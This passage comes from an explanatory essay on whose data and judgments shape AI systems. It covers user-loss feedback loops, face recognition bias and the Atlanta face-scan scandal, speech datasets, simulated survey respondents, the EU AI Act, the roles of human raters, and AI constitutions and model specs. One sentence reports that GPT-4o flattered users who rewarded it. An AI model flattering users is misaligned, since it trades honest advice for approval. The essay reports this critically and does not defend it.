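The weights can also change because some people stop using the system. In the simulation by Hashimoto and colleagues, where one of two groups almost vanished from the data after 500 rounds, the number of users follows this rule:

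$$\lambda_k^{(t+1)}=\lambda_k^{(t)}\,\nu\!\left(L_k(\theta^{(t)})\right)+b_k,\qquad \alpha_k^{(t+1)}=\frac{\lambda_k^{(t+1)}}{\sum_j\lambda_j^{(t+1)}}$$

Here $\lambda_k^{(t)}$ is the expected number of users from group $k$ in round $t$, and $b_k$ is the number of newcomers. $\nu$ gives the share of the group's users who stay, which falls as the group's loss $L_k$ rises. The developer then retrains the model on the new mix of users, in which group $k$'s share is $\alpha_k$.

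In the toy model, the right answer is 0 for group A and 1 for group B. Minimizing squared error gives a fitted number equal to B's share of the data, $\alpha_B$, so A's loss is $\alpha_B^2$ and B's is $(1-\alpha_B)^2$. Suppose that in each round, the fraction of each group that leaves equals its loss, and each group gains 1,000 newcomers. If both groups have 4,000 users, each loses 1,000 and gains 1,000, so their sizes stay the same. The run below starts slightly away from this balance.

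| Round | Users in A | Users in B | B's data share | Loss for A | Loss for B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 4,200 | 3,800 | 47.5% | 0.23 | 0.28 |
| 5 | 4,634 | 3,422 | 42.5% | 0.18 | 0.33 |
| 10 | 5,980 | 2,504 | 29.5% | 0.09 | 0.50 |
| 15 | 9,179 | 1,481 | 13.9% | 0.02 | 0.74 |
| 20 | 13,515 | 1,211 | 8.2% | 0.01 | 0.84 |

By round 20, most of B's users are newcomers who will soon leave. Yet the total number of users has risen from 8,000 to about 14,700, and the average loss among current users has fallen from 0.25 to 0.08. A company that watched only those two figures would think the product was improving.

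A model that could give each group its own answer would stop the loop. Hashimoto and colleagues also proposed a training method that interrupts the loop without information about who belongs to which group. It ignores examples with a small loss and gives extra weight to those with the largest. But mistaken or malicious examples can also have a large loss, so the method may give them extra weight too.

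To test the idea on people, the researchers had crowd workers retype tweets written in either African American or standard American English, using a keyboard with autocomplete. The autocomplete systems had learned from different mixtures of the two dialects. The workers then said whether they would keep using the system. With the new method, the share of workers assigned African American English who would stay rose from 0.7 to 0.85. But the researchers had assigned the dialects, and nobody actually left. They simulated later rounds from 1,000 survey responses because a live experiment would have cost too much.

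*Group Retention when Using Machine Learning in Sequential Decision Making* (2019) extends the result, proving that when users leave because of errors, the gap in representation can keep growing under certain conditions. However, there doesn't seem to be a published case of the whole loop in a deployed system. Showing it would require evidence that a group got worse service, left more often as a result, and then got still worse service from a model retrained on the remaining users.

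ChatGPT's early skew towards men disappeared, so an unequal start doesn't have to lead to a more unequal user base. New users can outnumber those who leave, and a chatbot also learns from web text and paid raters, which remain available when a user quits. The change in ChatGPT's user base is only weak evidence against the loop, because figures on current users don't show who tried the product and gave up. Anthropic found that people who had signed up at least six months earlier had more successful conversations, but cautioned that it doesn't observe people who had stopped using Claude.

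### What usage logs leave out

Developers can build tests from chat logs to make them resemble real use. These tests work well for the people already using the system, but a log contains only requests that people thought worth making. Suppose 1,000 people want help with official forms in a language that a chatbot writes badly. Nine hundred never try it, 80 ask one question and give up, and 20 find it useful and ask ten questions each. The log contains 280 questions, and 71 percent of them come from the 20 satisfied users.

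Weighting the log by country doesn't solve this. Anthropic found that in poorer countries with few users, early adopters with technical tasks still dominate. Giving Nigerian conversations five times the weight would raise their share of the log to Nigeria's share of the working-age population, but it might mostly give more weight to programming, and the needs of a market trader who has never used Claude would still be missing.

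Logs of first conversations by people who never came back may show what went wrong, although some of those people got the answer they needed. Requests from new users are a better guide to future users than requests from programmers who joined years ago. Anthropic's newer users, for example, more often ask for haikus and sports scores.

Asking users directly also leaves out people who don't use the product. For Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI*, an AI interviewer spoke with people in 159 countries and 70 languages, but all of them already used Claude. Outside researchers have even less to work with, since a few companies hold most of the data. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes a pilot in which three outside groups designed their own studies of the company's usage data. The company also warns that the public collections of chats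 lean towards casual use. Wider access of this kind would let researchers check how well a chatbot serves its users, but they would still have to ask non-users what they need.

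## Collecting data from the groups that are missing

Some companies have tried to fix poor results for a group by collecting more records of its members. The best-known case is face software. After researchers found that it worked much worse for some groups than for others, companies collected images of more varied faces, and one of those efforts became a scandal.

### Gender Shades

In spring 2017, Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ sold software that guessed whether a face was a man's or a woman's. *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) tested the three products and reported the results separately by skin type and sex. Because the existing benchmarks IJB-A and Adience contained so few darker-skinned women, Buolamwini and Gebru built a new one from official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden.

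The first three columns of figures show each group's share of a benchmark. The last three show how often each product misclassified the sex of people in that group on the new benchmark.

| Group | IJB-A | Adience | New benchmark | Microsoft | Face++ | IBM |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Darker women | 4.4% | 7.4% | 21.3% | 20.8% | 34.5% | 34.7% |
| Darker men | 16.0% | 6.4% | 25.0% | 6.0% | 0.7% | 12.0% |
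| Lighter women | 20.2% | 44.6% | 23.3% | 1.7% | 6.0% | 7.1% |
| Lighter men | 59.4% | 41.6% | 30.3% | 0.0% | 0.8% | 0.3% |

IBM's overall error rate was 12.1 percent. If its error rate within each group had stayed the same, its overall rate would have been about half that on tests with the same mix of people as the older benchmarks: 6.6 percent with Adience's mix and 5.1 percent with IJB-A's.

Poor image quality could have caused some of the gap, since the European portraits were generally sharper than the African ones. Buolamwini and Gebru looked at the South African portraits alone, which were good quality and showed people of many skin types. The gap remained, and every mistake Microsoft's product made on them involved a darker-skinned woman. The companies hadn't disclosed their training data, so Buolamwini and Gebru couldn't show that a shortage of such women in training was the cause.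 They thought skin colour might also be correlated with face shapes or styles of presentation that the training data lacked.

The companies' systems improved quickly. When Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test in August 2018, the error rate for darker women had fallen to 1.5 percent for Microsoft, 4.1 percent for Face++ and 17.0 percent for IBM. Microsoft said it had both expanded its training data and improved the classifier, so it is hard to say how much the new data contributed.

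### Official tests of face recognition

Guessing someone's sex is a different task from face recognition, which decides whether two photographs show the same person. A recognition system gives each pair of photographs a similarity score $s$ and declares a match if the score reaches a threshold $T$. The false match rate for group $g$ is

$$\text{FMR}_g=\Pr(s\ge T\mid\text{two different people from }g)$$

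The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tests face recognition algorithms that companies submit. *FRTE Demographics* explains that NIST sets one threshold per algorithm so that about 3 in 100,000 comparisons of different people produce a match overall, then compares the results across groups. If an algorithm generally gives higher scores to pairs of different people from one group, that group gets more false matches. Under-representation of the group in the training data can cause this.

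A small shift in scores can greatly increase the false match rate. Suppose scores for pairs of different people follow a bell curve and the threshold is four standard deviations above group A's average. About 1 in 32,000 of group A's comparisons will be a false match. If group B's average is one standard deviation higher, its rate is about 1 in 740, or 43 times as high.

*Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes*, a 2026 report from the Federation of American Scientists, summarizes NIST's results as of March 2025. Among the ten best algorithms, the false match rate was on average 23 times as high for West Africans as for Eastern Europeans, and 4.6 times as high for women as for men. The top algorithm wrongly matched about 1 in 15,000 pairs of Eastern European men aged 35 to 50, but about 1 in 50 pairs of West African women over 65. Differences in missed matches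 were much smaller.

*Face Recognition*, a June NIST presentation by Grother (2026), gives a newer example. Among men aged 20 to 35, one algorithm wrongly matched about 1 in 24,000 pairs of men born in Poland and 1 in 1,550 pairs of men born in Ghana.

These ratios are rough for narrow groups, and photographs from different countries may differ in lighting or in how many identities are mislabelled. The chief scientist of one face recognition company told the Federation of American Scientists that the racial gap in practice is a factor of about 1.5. This is far below NIST's figures, and the company has an interest in reporting a low number. Accuracy has improved greatly since 2018, but the relative gap has not closed.

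There is fairly good evidence that a group's share of the training data affects how well face recognition works for that group. Algorithms developed in East Asia do better on East Asian faces and Western ones do better on white faces, probably because of the data each was trained on. But equal numbers of images aren't enough. The BUPT-Balancedface training set had as many Asian and Indian images as white and African ones, but the Asian and Indian faces consistently appeared larger in the frame. Some leading developers have greatly reduced the gaps between groups over several versions of their software, while the gaps in others' software have grown.

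### The Atlanta face scans

In 2019 Google was preparing the Pixel 4, a phone that unlocked when its owner looked at it. Google wanted the feature to work for all skin tones, so it hired contractors through the staffing agency Randstad to scan volunteers' faces. On 2 October the *New York Daily News* reported that the contractors had gone to several American cities to find people with darker skin and had offered $5 gift cards for a scan.

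One unnamed former worker told the newspaper that workers in Atlanta were told to look for homeless Black people because they were less likely to talk to the media. Another said contractors in California were told to look for homeless people and students, who would probably want the gift cards. Several said Randstad's managers had urged them to rush people through the consent forms and to tell them the phone wasn't recording, according to The New York Times' *Atlanta Asks Google Whether It Targeted Black Homeless People* (2019). *Why Did Google Offer Black People $5 to Harvest Their Faces?* (Kahn, 2019) describes a "selfie game" in which people followed a dot on the screen while the phone captured their faces. In Los Angeles, contractors allegedly mentioned a state law that let people exchange the cards for cash (Route Fifty, *How an Attempt at Correcting Bias in Tech Goes Wrong*, 2019).

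Accounts differ on Google's role. Kahn writes that some workers blamed Google managers for the order to target homeless people. But The New York Times reports that the worker who described the Atlanta order said no Google manager was present when Randstad gave it.

Atlanta's city attorney, Nina Hickson, demanded an explanation from Google. In a letter quoted in 11Alive's *Atlanta demands Google explain 'profoundly alarming' report accusing company of targeting homeless*, she wrote that homeless residents do not lose their rights to dignity and respect. Google suspended the work, and two executives called the reported tactics "very disturbing" in an email to staff. They said Google had told contractors to be truthful and obtain consent. A spokesman said the company encrypted the scans, used them only for research and would delete them afterwards. Randstad declined to comment.

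Google's investigation later found that the conduct had broken its policies and did not follow its training or scripts. In a statement published by the television station WTSP, the company said it would do such work only on its own sites. That gives Google more control over what contractors tell people, but it also limits recording to people who are able and willing to visit, who are probably less varied than people in a public park.

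The scans may well have served their technical purpose, since training on more dark-skinned faces could reduce the false matches that let strangers unlock a dark-skinned owner's phone. But few of the people scanned in an Atlanta park were likely to buy the phone. Google would have used their faces to improve the system for its customers, and the people scanned would have received $5. Their group's share of the data also doesn't show whether anyone told them the truth.

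Companies should also get people's consent, in addition to paying them and being honest with them. In 2019 IBM released a more diverse set of a million faces for researchers. It had taken the photos from Flickr and other public sites without asking the people in them. Kahn uses both cases to argue that companies keep mistreating people while trying to correct bias.

### Who benefits from better recognition

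Some critics think that companies shouldn't try to improve face recognition for Black people at all. Malkia Devich Cyril, then director of the racial justice group MediaJustice, argued in Stanford CIS's *Google reportedly targeted people with 'dark skin' to improve facial recognition* that nobody should aim to make the technology "easier to use against people of color". On this view, even informed consent and generous pay would not have made Google's project acceptable.

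This objection is stronger for police searches than for phones. Buolamwini and Gebru cite research showing that African Americans, though scarce in the benchmarks, are more likely than others to be subjected to police face searches. Fewer false matches would protect some of them. The Federation of American Scientists counts at least nine wrongful arrests, mostly of Black people, linked to mistaken matches in the United States. Christopher Gatlin spent 17 months in jail after police ran a face search on a grainy picture of a partly covered face. But a more accurate system also makes it easier for police to find and watch people, and a community may object to that too.

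Britain shows how much depends on the user. Police there run about 25,000 searches a month against some 19 million custody photographs. *Summary* (2025), a government page, reports that an independent test found that, in limited circumstances, the algorithm was more likely to wrongly return people from some groups. At one lower setting, searches wrongly returned somebody for 0.04 percent of white subjects, 4 percent of Asian subjects and 5.5 percent of Black subjects, according to a news story in the AI Incident Database.

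Liberty Investigates' *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* reports that the bias had been known for over a year, and that police forces had successfully argued against a more accurate version because it gave them fewer potential suspects. The government has since bought another algorithm, which it says can run without significant differences between groups. More training data could not have settled the disagreement over the old algorithm, because the police preferred extra leads to fewer false matches.

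### Speech collected by its speakers

Several language projects have given more control to the people they record, or to institutions close to them. By 2025, African Next Voices, led by African researchers and funded by the Gates Foundation, had recorded about 9,000 hours of speech in 18 languages from Kenya, Nigeria and South Africa, an average of 500 hours per language. If the foundation's reported $2.2 million covered the whole cost, each hour cost about $240, and the speakers would have received only part of that.

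In February 2026 Google released WAXAL, a speech collection covering 21 African languages. Universities and other organisations in Africa did much of the recording and kept ownership of what they collected. The licence lets anyone use the recordings, including commercially. Open licensing is the quickest way to get a language into many products, but it makes it hard for speakers to influence what companies build with their recordings.

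Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand, kept control of the speech data it collected. In 2018 it ran a competition in which about 2,500 people recorded more than 300 hours of spoken Māori in ten days. It used the recordings to build its own speech recognizer and declined to give them to outside companies. Under its licence, the broadcaster is a guardian of the data, which can be used only in ways that benefit Māori people.

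With this approach, a general-purpose assistant may understand Māori less well than it could. A community may reasonably accept that drawback, particularly if its own recognizer works. Guardianship also raises the question of who may speak for the community when its members disagree, which a data share can't settle. For example, someone who recorded phrases for the competition might be happy for every phone to use them.

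The Atlanta project and Te Hiku's competition both used small rewards to collect more data on an under-recorded group. They differed in whether people knew what they were contributing to and whether someone answerable to them controlled the result.

### Weighting and small tests

Before recording thousands of people, a developer can try methods that need fewer new records. The cheapest is to give more weight to the records that exist. A standard formula shows what this costs. If person $i$ has weight $w_i$, the weighted sample is about as informative as an unweighted one of size

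$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

Suppose a group makes up 20 percent of the population but only 20 of 1,000 records. To match the population, each of those 20 records must be given a weight of ten, which reduces the effective sample size from 1,000 to about 380. Weighting also can't add kinds of people who are absent from the data, which was the problem with reweighting in Amsterdam.

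Testing for a large gap in error rates between groups takes far less data than training. *Gender Shades* included only about 271 darker-skinned women, so IBM's 34.7 percent error rate for them had a margin of error of about 6 points. That was still precise enough to distinguish it from the 0.3 percent rate for lighter-skinned men. The benchmark used portraits already on government websites, from parliaments chosen because they had many women and a range of skin types. A larger convenience sample would not have given the same coverage.

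Rare errors are harder to measure with a small test. For a face matcher, 271 people form 36,585 different pairs. At a false match rate of 1 in 50, a tester would see about 730 false matches, but at 1 in 15,000 they would see only two or three, too few to compare two good algorithms. NIST uses more than a billion pairs. A small test can therefore reveal a serious failure but is poorly suited to certifying that a small gap has closed.

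### Synthetic faces and simulated respondents

Kahn suggested in 2019 that synthetic, or computer-generated, data might eventually remove the need to collect so many real faces. It can help with some errors more than others. A developer can generate versions of one person's photograph with different lighting or camera angles to teach a system that they all show the same person, which should reduce missed matches.

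Reducing false matches requires images of many different people. The Federation of American Scientists gives the extreme example of a system trained on images of only one Black person, which would probably learn to associate dark skin with that individual. A thousand altered pictures of the same person would not fix this, because the system needs to learn how Black people's faces differ from each other. An image generator could produce new faces, but they would probably vary too little if it had learned from only a few real ones.

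The equivalent for opinions is a *simulated respondent*, a language model prompted to answer a survey as if it were a person of a given age, country and so on. This is much cheaper than recruiting the broader rater pools that some preference datasets use. Dey and colleagues review studies in which this method gave inconsistent results. The models tended to over-represent majority views, and adding demographic details to the prompt sometimes made their answers match a particular group less closely.

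Their own tests also show that a model can do well on one kind of question and badly on another. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.76 for Indians' answers to multiple-choice questions about values, while a small Llama model scored 0.52. On open-ended questions about Indian cultural norms, Gemini scored 0.39 and Llama 0.48. Gemini also did slightly worse than Llama on cultural norms in the other four countries, though the margins of error are wide. CultureLLM, a model trained on survey answers, did poorly, which suggests that such training isn't a dependable fix.

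Asking more simulated people doesn't correct a biased simulation. Suppose 40 percent of a group supports a policy, but the simulated members support it 50 percent of the time. Ten thousand of them will give an answer very close to 50 percent. The typical error of a real random sample of $n$ people is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.4\times0.6}{n}}$$

which equals 10 percentage points when $n$ is 24. In this example, the ten thousand simulated people are no better than two dozen real ones.

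A researcher can combine interviews with simulated responses by simulating the whole group, interviewing a small random sample of it, and correcting the simulated average by the average difference between real and simulated answers in that sample. With 200 interviews and a simulation that gets 80 percent of individual answers right, with mistakes equally common in both directions, the result is about as precise as 240 interviews. If the simulation gets only 60 percent right, the result is as precise as 120 interviews, so the researcher would do better to use the 200 interviews alone. Only the interviews can show how accurate the simulation is, so simulated respondents are hardest to trust for groups whose answers nobody has collected.

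### What the EU AI Act asks of training data

The EU's AI Act makes some of this a legal duty for systems it classes as high-risk. These include systems for scoring credit, deciding on public benefits and managing workers, as well as police face searches. A phone feature that only confirms the owner's identity is not on the list.

Article 10 requires the data for training and testing such systems to be relevant, sufficiently representative, and as complete and free of errors as possible for the system's purpose. The data must have statistical properties suited to the people the system is meant to be used on, and must take account of the place and setting. Providers must also document where the data came from, look for gaps and check it for bias.

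A provider often can't check for bias without knowing sensitive traits such as ethnicity, as was the case with Britain's benefit claimants. The Act allows providers to process such data to detect and correct bias, under strict safeguards, but only if other data, including synthetic data, would not be enough. It doesn't require a particular share of the data for each group, and the meaning of "sufficiently representative" is left largely to technical standards and regulators. Article 10 also doesn't specify what the people recorded should be paid or whether they should have a say in the system's purpose. Consent rules and other limits on collecting personal data come mainly from the EU's data protection law.

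The Act originally set these duties to begin on 2 August 2026 for most high-risk uses. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until 2 December 2027 at the latest for uses such as credit scoring and until 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

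## Whether being in the data gives people a say

More representative data can make a system more accurate for the people it affects, but it doesn't necessarily give them any influence over what the system does. Rotterdam had 315 pieces of information about each welfare recipient, and Uber has years of records on its drivers, but neither the recipients nor the drivers helped choose the model's objective. Raters differ because they supply judgments about how a model should behave. One might compare people left out of the rater pool to citizens without a vote.

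### The argument from representation

Spelled out, the comparison leads to a charge of injustice:

1. Developers fit an aligned model's standards partly to the judgments of people they choose to ask.
2. Those people differ from the people the model affects.
3. People should have influence over a system because it affects them, or because everyone has equal standing.
4. Present practice is therefore unjust.

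Developers do use raters' judgments in this way, but someone could join the pool and still have almost no effect on the model. Raters choose only among the answers a company shows them, usually under instructions the company wrote. The company also decides how much weight to give those choices relative to its other training signals.

Raters have also tended to be more Western and more educated than users. This affects the model only where people with different backgrounds judge answers differently. Nearly everyone wants accurate facts, for example, but views on how a chatbot should talk about religion vary widely. Someone who argues that people deserve equal standing would object to the imbalance even where views coincide, just as a parliament elected only by men would be unjust even if women would have voted the same way.

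The premise about influence is the hardest to defend, partly because its two grounds can give different answers. Take a city of 600,000 people, 30,000 of them on welfare, that is deciding how to use a fraud model. With equal votes, the recipients have 5 percent of the say. If influence should follow from being affected, and the model matters 20 times as much to a recipient as to anyone else, they should have

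$$\frac{30{,}000\times20}{30{,}000\times20+570{,}000}\approx51\text{ percent}$$

The factor of 20 is invented, and there is no agreed way to measure the real figure. Even listing the people a chatbot affects is hard. They include its users, a colleague discussed in a user's email, and translators who lose work to it. The list also depends on how the chatbot behaves, which is what has yet to be decided. Equal standing avoids these problems but requires deciding who is included, which could be a product's users, a country's citizens or everyone alive.

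People can also influence a technology without being in its training data. Drivers influence car safety through legislatures and courts, and by buying other cars. A patient mainly needs a drug-dosing model to be right, and needs someone to be held accountable if it isn't. The case for a direct say is strongest when the question is about values and the people affected can neither avoid the technology nor get help from the law.

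Much of the technical work on alignment does not address these questions. Gabriel and Ghazavi (2021) observe in *The Challenge of Value Alignment* that most of it considers one person and one agent, and they argue that aligning AI with a whole society also needs serious thought.

### Extension, evidence and authority

Whether a skewed pool of raters is unfair, or even inaccurate, depends on the raters' role. The philosophical paper *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three possible roles.

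Under *extension*, raters apply the developer's judgment to cases the developer has no time to judge, and the developer can overrule them freely. OpenAI's InstructGPT team wrote that "we are aligning to our preferences", meaning those of the researchers. It chose raters partly by how often they agreed with the researchers, with a soft cut-off of 75 percent.

When a rating is treated as *evidence*, it gives the developer a reason to believe something, either about a fact, such as whether a dose is safe, or about what a community thinks, such as whether it finds a word offensive. Anthropic's early work was closer to this, because Anthropic let raters interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit and didn't select them for agreement.

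Under *authority*, raters' judgments count because of who the raters are. Coyne compares them to a "mini-legislature" that decides on the public's behalf. To play this role, the raters must be a random or representative group, and the developer must agree to be bound by their decisions.

If members of a religion make up 30 percent of the population but only 10 percent of the raters, the majority view among raters on whether a joke about that religion is offensive can be the opposite of the majority view in the population. For example, if 80 percent of members and 40 percent of everyone else find the joke offensive, 44 percent of raters would object (0.1 × 80 + 0.9 × 40), compared with 52 percent of the population (0.3 × 80 + 0.7 × 40).

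| Role of the raters | What the skewed pool gets wrong | Remedy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Extension | Nothing, if the raters apply the developer's view correctly | Clearer instructions |
| Evidence about facts | It may miss harms that members are better placed to notice | Raters with relevant knowledge or experience |
| Evidence about preferences | It puts the share who object at 44 percent instead of 52 | A representative sample, or weights |
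| Authority | It gives members too small a part in the decision | Random selection and a binding result |

Giving each member's rating more weight, or accurately simulating the missing members, would bring the estimate up to 52 percent. Either method could be enough if the developer only wants evidence about preferences, but the missing people would still have no vote, even if the developer correctly predicted how they would vote.

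This also shows why a more varied pool of raters may change very little. Suppose a company recruits from many more countries but still requires applicants to agree with its researchers on at least 75 of 100 test comparisons. An applicant who agrees with the researchers 85 percent of the time will almost certainly pass, while one who agrees 70 percent of the time has about a one in six chance. The raters would come from more countries but mostly share the researchers' views.

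Coyne calls it *misattribution* when a company's description of its raters doesn't match how it uses them. If a company presents its raters as representatives of the public but overrules them when they disagree, it seems to share responsibility for the results while keeping control. Vague instructions cause a different problem. When OpenAI asked raters to make sure outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", some may have applied company policy and others their own standards, in which case the reward model learned from a mixture of the two.

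Coyne advises collecting judgments separately for different kinds of question. A company can set its product's tone itself, since it has a legitimate interest in how the product talks. It should ask knowledgeable people about medication, survey the community about offensive language, and seek binding public input on political controversies. One of Coyne's examples of a controversy is whether a model should say who won the 2020 US presidential election or refuse to answer. The public might reasonably decide whether a chatbot should discuss elections, but it shouldn't be able to vote for a false result. Coyne's argument is about refusals, so it doesn't require giving the public that power.

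On Coyne's account, authority depends partly on the developer's consent, which the developer can withdraw. Coyne points out that governments also set up independent agencies, but those are usually backed by law. A panel that a company can dissolve after an inconvenient decision has much less authority than a legislature, however carefully the company chose the panel's members.

### Correct answers, adapted preferences and majorities

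One objection to counting everyone equally is that some questions have correct answers. The usual defence of large panels is Condorcet's jury theorem. If people judge independently and each is right more than half the time, the majority becomes more reliable as the group grows, but it becomes less reliable if each is right less than half the time.

Imagine that a message contains a coded threat against a small community. Members recognize it 90 percent of the time and other people 40 percent of the time. In a representative pool where members are a tenth of the raters, the average chance of recognizing it is

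$$0.1\times0.9+0.9\times0.4=0.45$$

A majority of 1,000 such raters would almost always miss the threat. If members made up half the pool, the average would be 0.65 and the majority would almost always be right. For such questions, a proportional pool can be much worse than a deliberately unrepresentative one.

Despite this objection, people still need a say, because somebody has to decide what to measure. The hospital model in Obermeyer and colleagues' study predicted cost accurately, but its designers' choice to predict cost instead of illness was partly a choice about what the care programme was for. Patients had a stake in that choice, and accuracy tests could not settle it.

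Another objection is that preferences adapt to deprivation. People who have never had something often stop expecting it, and may say they are content. Chatbot users might do this too, by rating answers against what they expected. Someone used to good answers in English may then give a neutral rating to an answer worth 90 out of 100, while someone used to terrible answers in Amharic may be pleased with one worth 50. A developer that counted both ratings equally would conclude that it should work on its English.

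But it would be dangerous to let developers discount any preference they consider adapted. They could use this reasoning to ignore poor people whenever poor people disagreed with them. Comfortable people's preferences have adapted to their circumstances too. It seems better to show people what they could have and ask again. In this example, developers might let Amharic speakers compare the weak answer with one by a good human writer. If they still preferred the weak answer, the developers would have little reason to overrule them.

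Majorities can also wrong minorities, even when everybody has a vote. Coyne notes that majority rule is easier to accept when people vote on many issues and have other chances to win. Someone with an independent 60 percent chance of being in the majority on each of 20 questions has about a 1 in 90 million chance of losing every time. A small religious group that disagrees with everyone else on all 20 will lose every time, even if the pool represents it perfectly.

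Giving such a group extra weight helps only up to a point, since other people also have a claim to be counted. A model can give different users different answers when they ask for a prayer or a recipe, but this doesn't resolve disputes about how the model treats third parties, such as whether it will write insults about the group for someone else. In those disputes, the group needs a right that no majority of raters can override. Such rights limit what people should be able to achieve by having a say, and the argument from representation has to allow for them.

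### When preferences are the wrong target

Some critics think developers shouldn't fit models to preferences at all. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment*, distinguishes several things a model could follow, including a person's instructions, intentions, preferences, interests and values, which can differ. For example, many users gave a thumbs-up to GPT-4o's flattery, but a person who enjoys flattery may also benefit from frank advice and value honesty.

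Gabriel sees the central task as finding fair principles that people can endorse despite their moral disagreements, without first settling which morality is true. How much representation this requires depends on how ambitious the aim is. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) quotes Gabriel's distinction between a minimalist aim, which ties AI to "some plausible schema of human value" and avoids unsafe outcomes, and a maximalist one, which seeks the best values for a whole society or the world. Many different schemas would satisfy the minimalist aim, so a company pursuing it could reasonably consult fewer people than one that claims to act for all of humanity, which has more to justify.

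Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) object in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that preferences leave out much of what people mean by their values, and that some values can't be placed on a single scale. Someone comparing a consoling reply with a frank one can be made to pick, and the Bradley–Terry formula will then give each reply a number. But the choice doesn't show why the person made it, or that they weighed comfort and candour in the same units.

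Their alternative is to align a system with standards suited to its social role, just as people expect different things of a doctor and a defence lawyer. This fits the cases in this field well. A welfare office's model could be held to a standard of fair procedure that doesn't depend on how many residents dislike welfare recipients. But Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also want all the relevant stakeholders to negotiate and agree on the standards, so the question of who takes part arises when the standards are written instead of when answers are rated. Their criticism is a good reason to doubt that better rater pools are enough, but it doesn't answer the complaint that some people have no say.

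### Principles written by companies

Companies already write some of these standards. In Constitutional AI, a method Anthropic has used since 2023, a language model applies written principles to model outputs, doing work that human raters would otherwise do. Anthropic now also has Claude use its constitution to write practice conversations and rank possible responses, and both can be used to train later models.

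This moves influence from the raters to whoever writes the principles, and partly to the model that interprets them. How a model interprets a word like "fair" depends largely on its pretraining text. Coyne therefore treats Constitutional AI as a mixture, in which the principles extend the designers' judgment and the model's interpretation draws on everyone who wrote that text. People who write a lot online get some influence this way without being chosen for it.

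*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes itself as the final authority on Anthropic's vision for the model. Its credited authors are Anthropic staff, "several Claude models" and other contributors. Anthropic's announcement post describes feedback from external experts and earlier Claude models but mentions no survey of the public. Willison counted fifteen named outside reviewers, two of them Catholic clergymen. Experts can improve a text considerably, but by Coyne's criteria these invited reviewers supply evidence and have no authority.

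The constitution also distinguishes *principals*, such as the businesses that build on Claude and the people who chat with it, who can give it instructions, from third parties, who can't but whose interests Claude should still give weight to. If a landlord asks for help with a letter to a tenant, the landlord directs the work and the tenant depends on the model to take tenants' interests seriously. Companies could hardly let everyone mentioned in a conversation give instructions. Because third parties can't change any settings, the general principles matter more to them.

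OpenAI's equivalent document is the Model Spec. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* introduces the October 2026 version, which is based on five values: the model should follow what people really intend, limit harm, be honest and open, support people's ability to decide for themselves, and act with care. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI writes the Spec and sets the boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the model's work subject to both. Users therefore have considerable control over their own conversations but none over the boundaries.

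OpenAI defends this division of control in a post about its approach. It argues that training models to choose which instructions to obey based on its own view of what is good for society would mean "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". That's a fair reason to leave most choices to users, but it doesn't make OpenAI neutral, because the company still decides which choices to leave to them.

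Under OpenAI's new Model Spec, a model should not treat "its prediction of what the user might eventually decide" as the user's decision, as quoted by the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*. The same reasoning would count against a company that polled simulated members of the public and called the result public input.

Mowshowitz also points out that OpenAI's document consists mainly of rules for action, while Anthropic's relies more on character and judgment. This affects how much the public could control by approving the text. People who vote for a rule know roughly what they are getting, but if they vote for good judgment, they leave most of the decisions for the model to make later. Askell and colleagues accept that judgment is less predictable and harder to evaluate than rules, but think it works better in new situations.

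Written principles have an advantage over ratings because outsiders can read them and object. *Claude’s AI Constitution Series*, an Integrity Institute critique by Wimmer, Ferentinos and colleagues, asks Anthropic to base its undefined ethical terms on human rights law. Governments negotiated that law, so it has some claim to represent people outside the company, and it protects minorities from majorities. But it would leave many everyday questions open, such as how blunt a chatbot should be with someone who is grieving.

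In the constitution, Anthropic tells Claude to judge attempts to gain or use power by their process, accountability and transparency. The same test is useful for judging how Anthropic wrote the constitution. Anthropic does well on transparency, since anyone can read and reuse the full text. Selling a better product is one of the constitution's examples of a fair process. On accountability, Anthropic is subject to courts, the press and competition, but the public has no procedure for rejecting a principle.

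### What the companies asked the public

Both companies have tried asking outsiders for input. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, had about 1,000 Americans propose and vote on principles for a chatbot, then used the results to train an experimental model. Coyne discusses this method as Collective Constitutional AI. Anthropic later added one principle from the exercise, on respect for disability rights, to the constitution it used for Claude 3. The participants were all American, although Claude is used around the world, and even they could not require Anthropic to adopt more than it chose to.

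OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a more international exercise with a little over 1,000 people in 19 countries. About a third lived in the United States. Participants could explain their choices in their own language, but they had to be able to read English, which excluded most of the world's roughly 8 billion people. Even a fair lottery open to everyone would have given each person about a 1 in 8 million chance of getting one of 1,000 places.

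Each participant saw between 5 and 20 prompts that OpenAI had selected, ranked four answers to each, and explained the ranking. Participants didn't review the Model Spec itself. A model then ranked the same answers according to the Spec. On average, people agreed with the model's rankings about 80 percent of the time. Agreement was high on honesty and fairness. The main disagreements were over political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

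The 80 percent figure is some evidence that the Spec isn't far from what many people want, but weaker evidence that the public approves of it. The model that applied the Spec had been trained on data about human preferences, which OpenAI acknowledges probably influenced its interpretation, so its rankings might have matched people's choices fairly well even under a different text.

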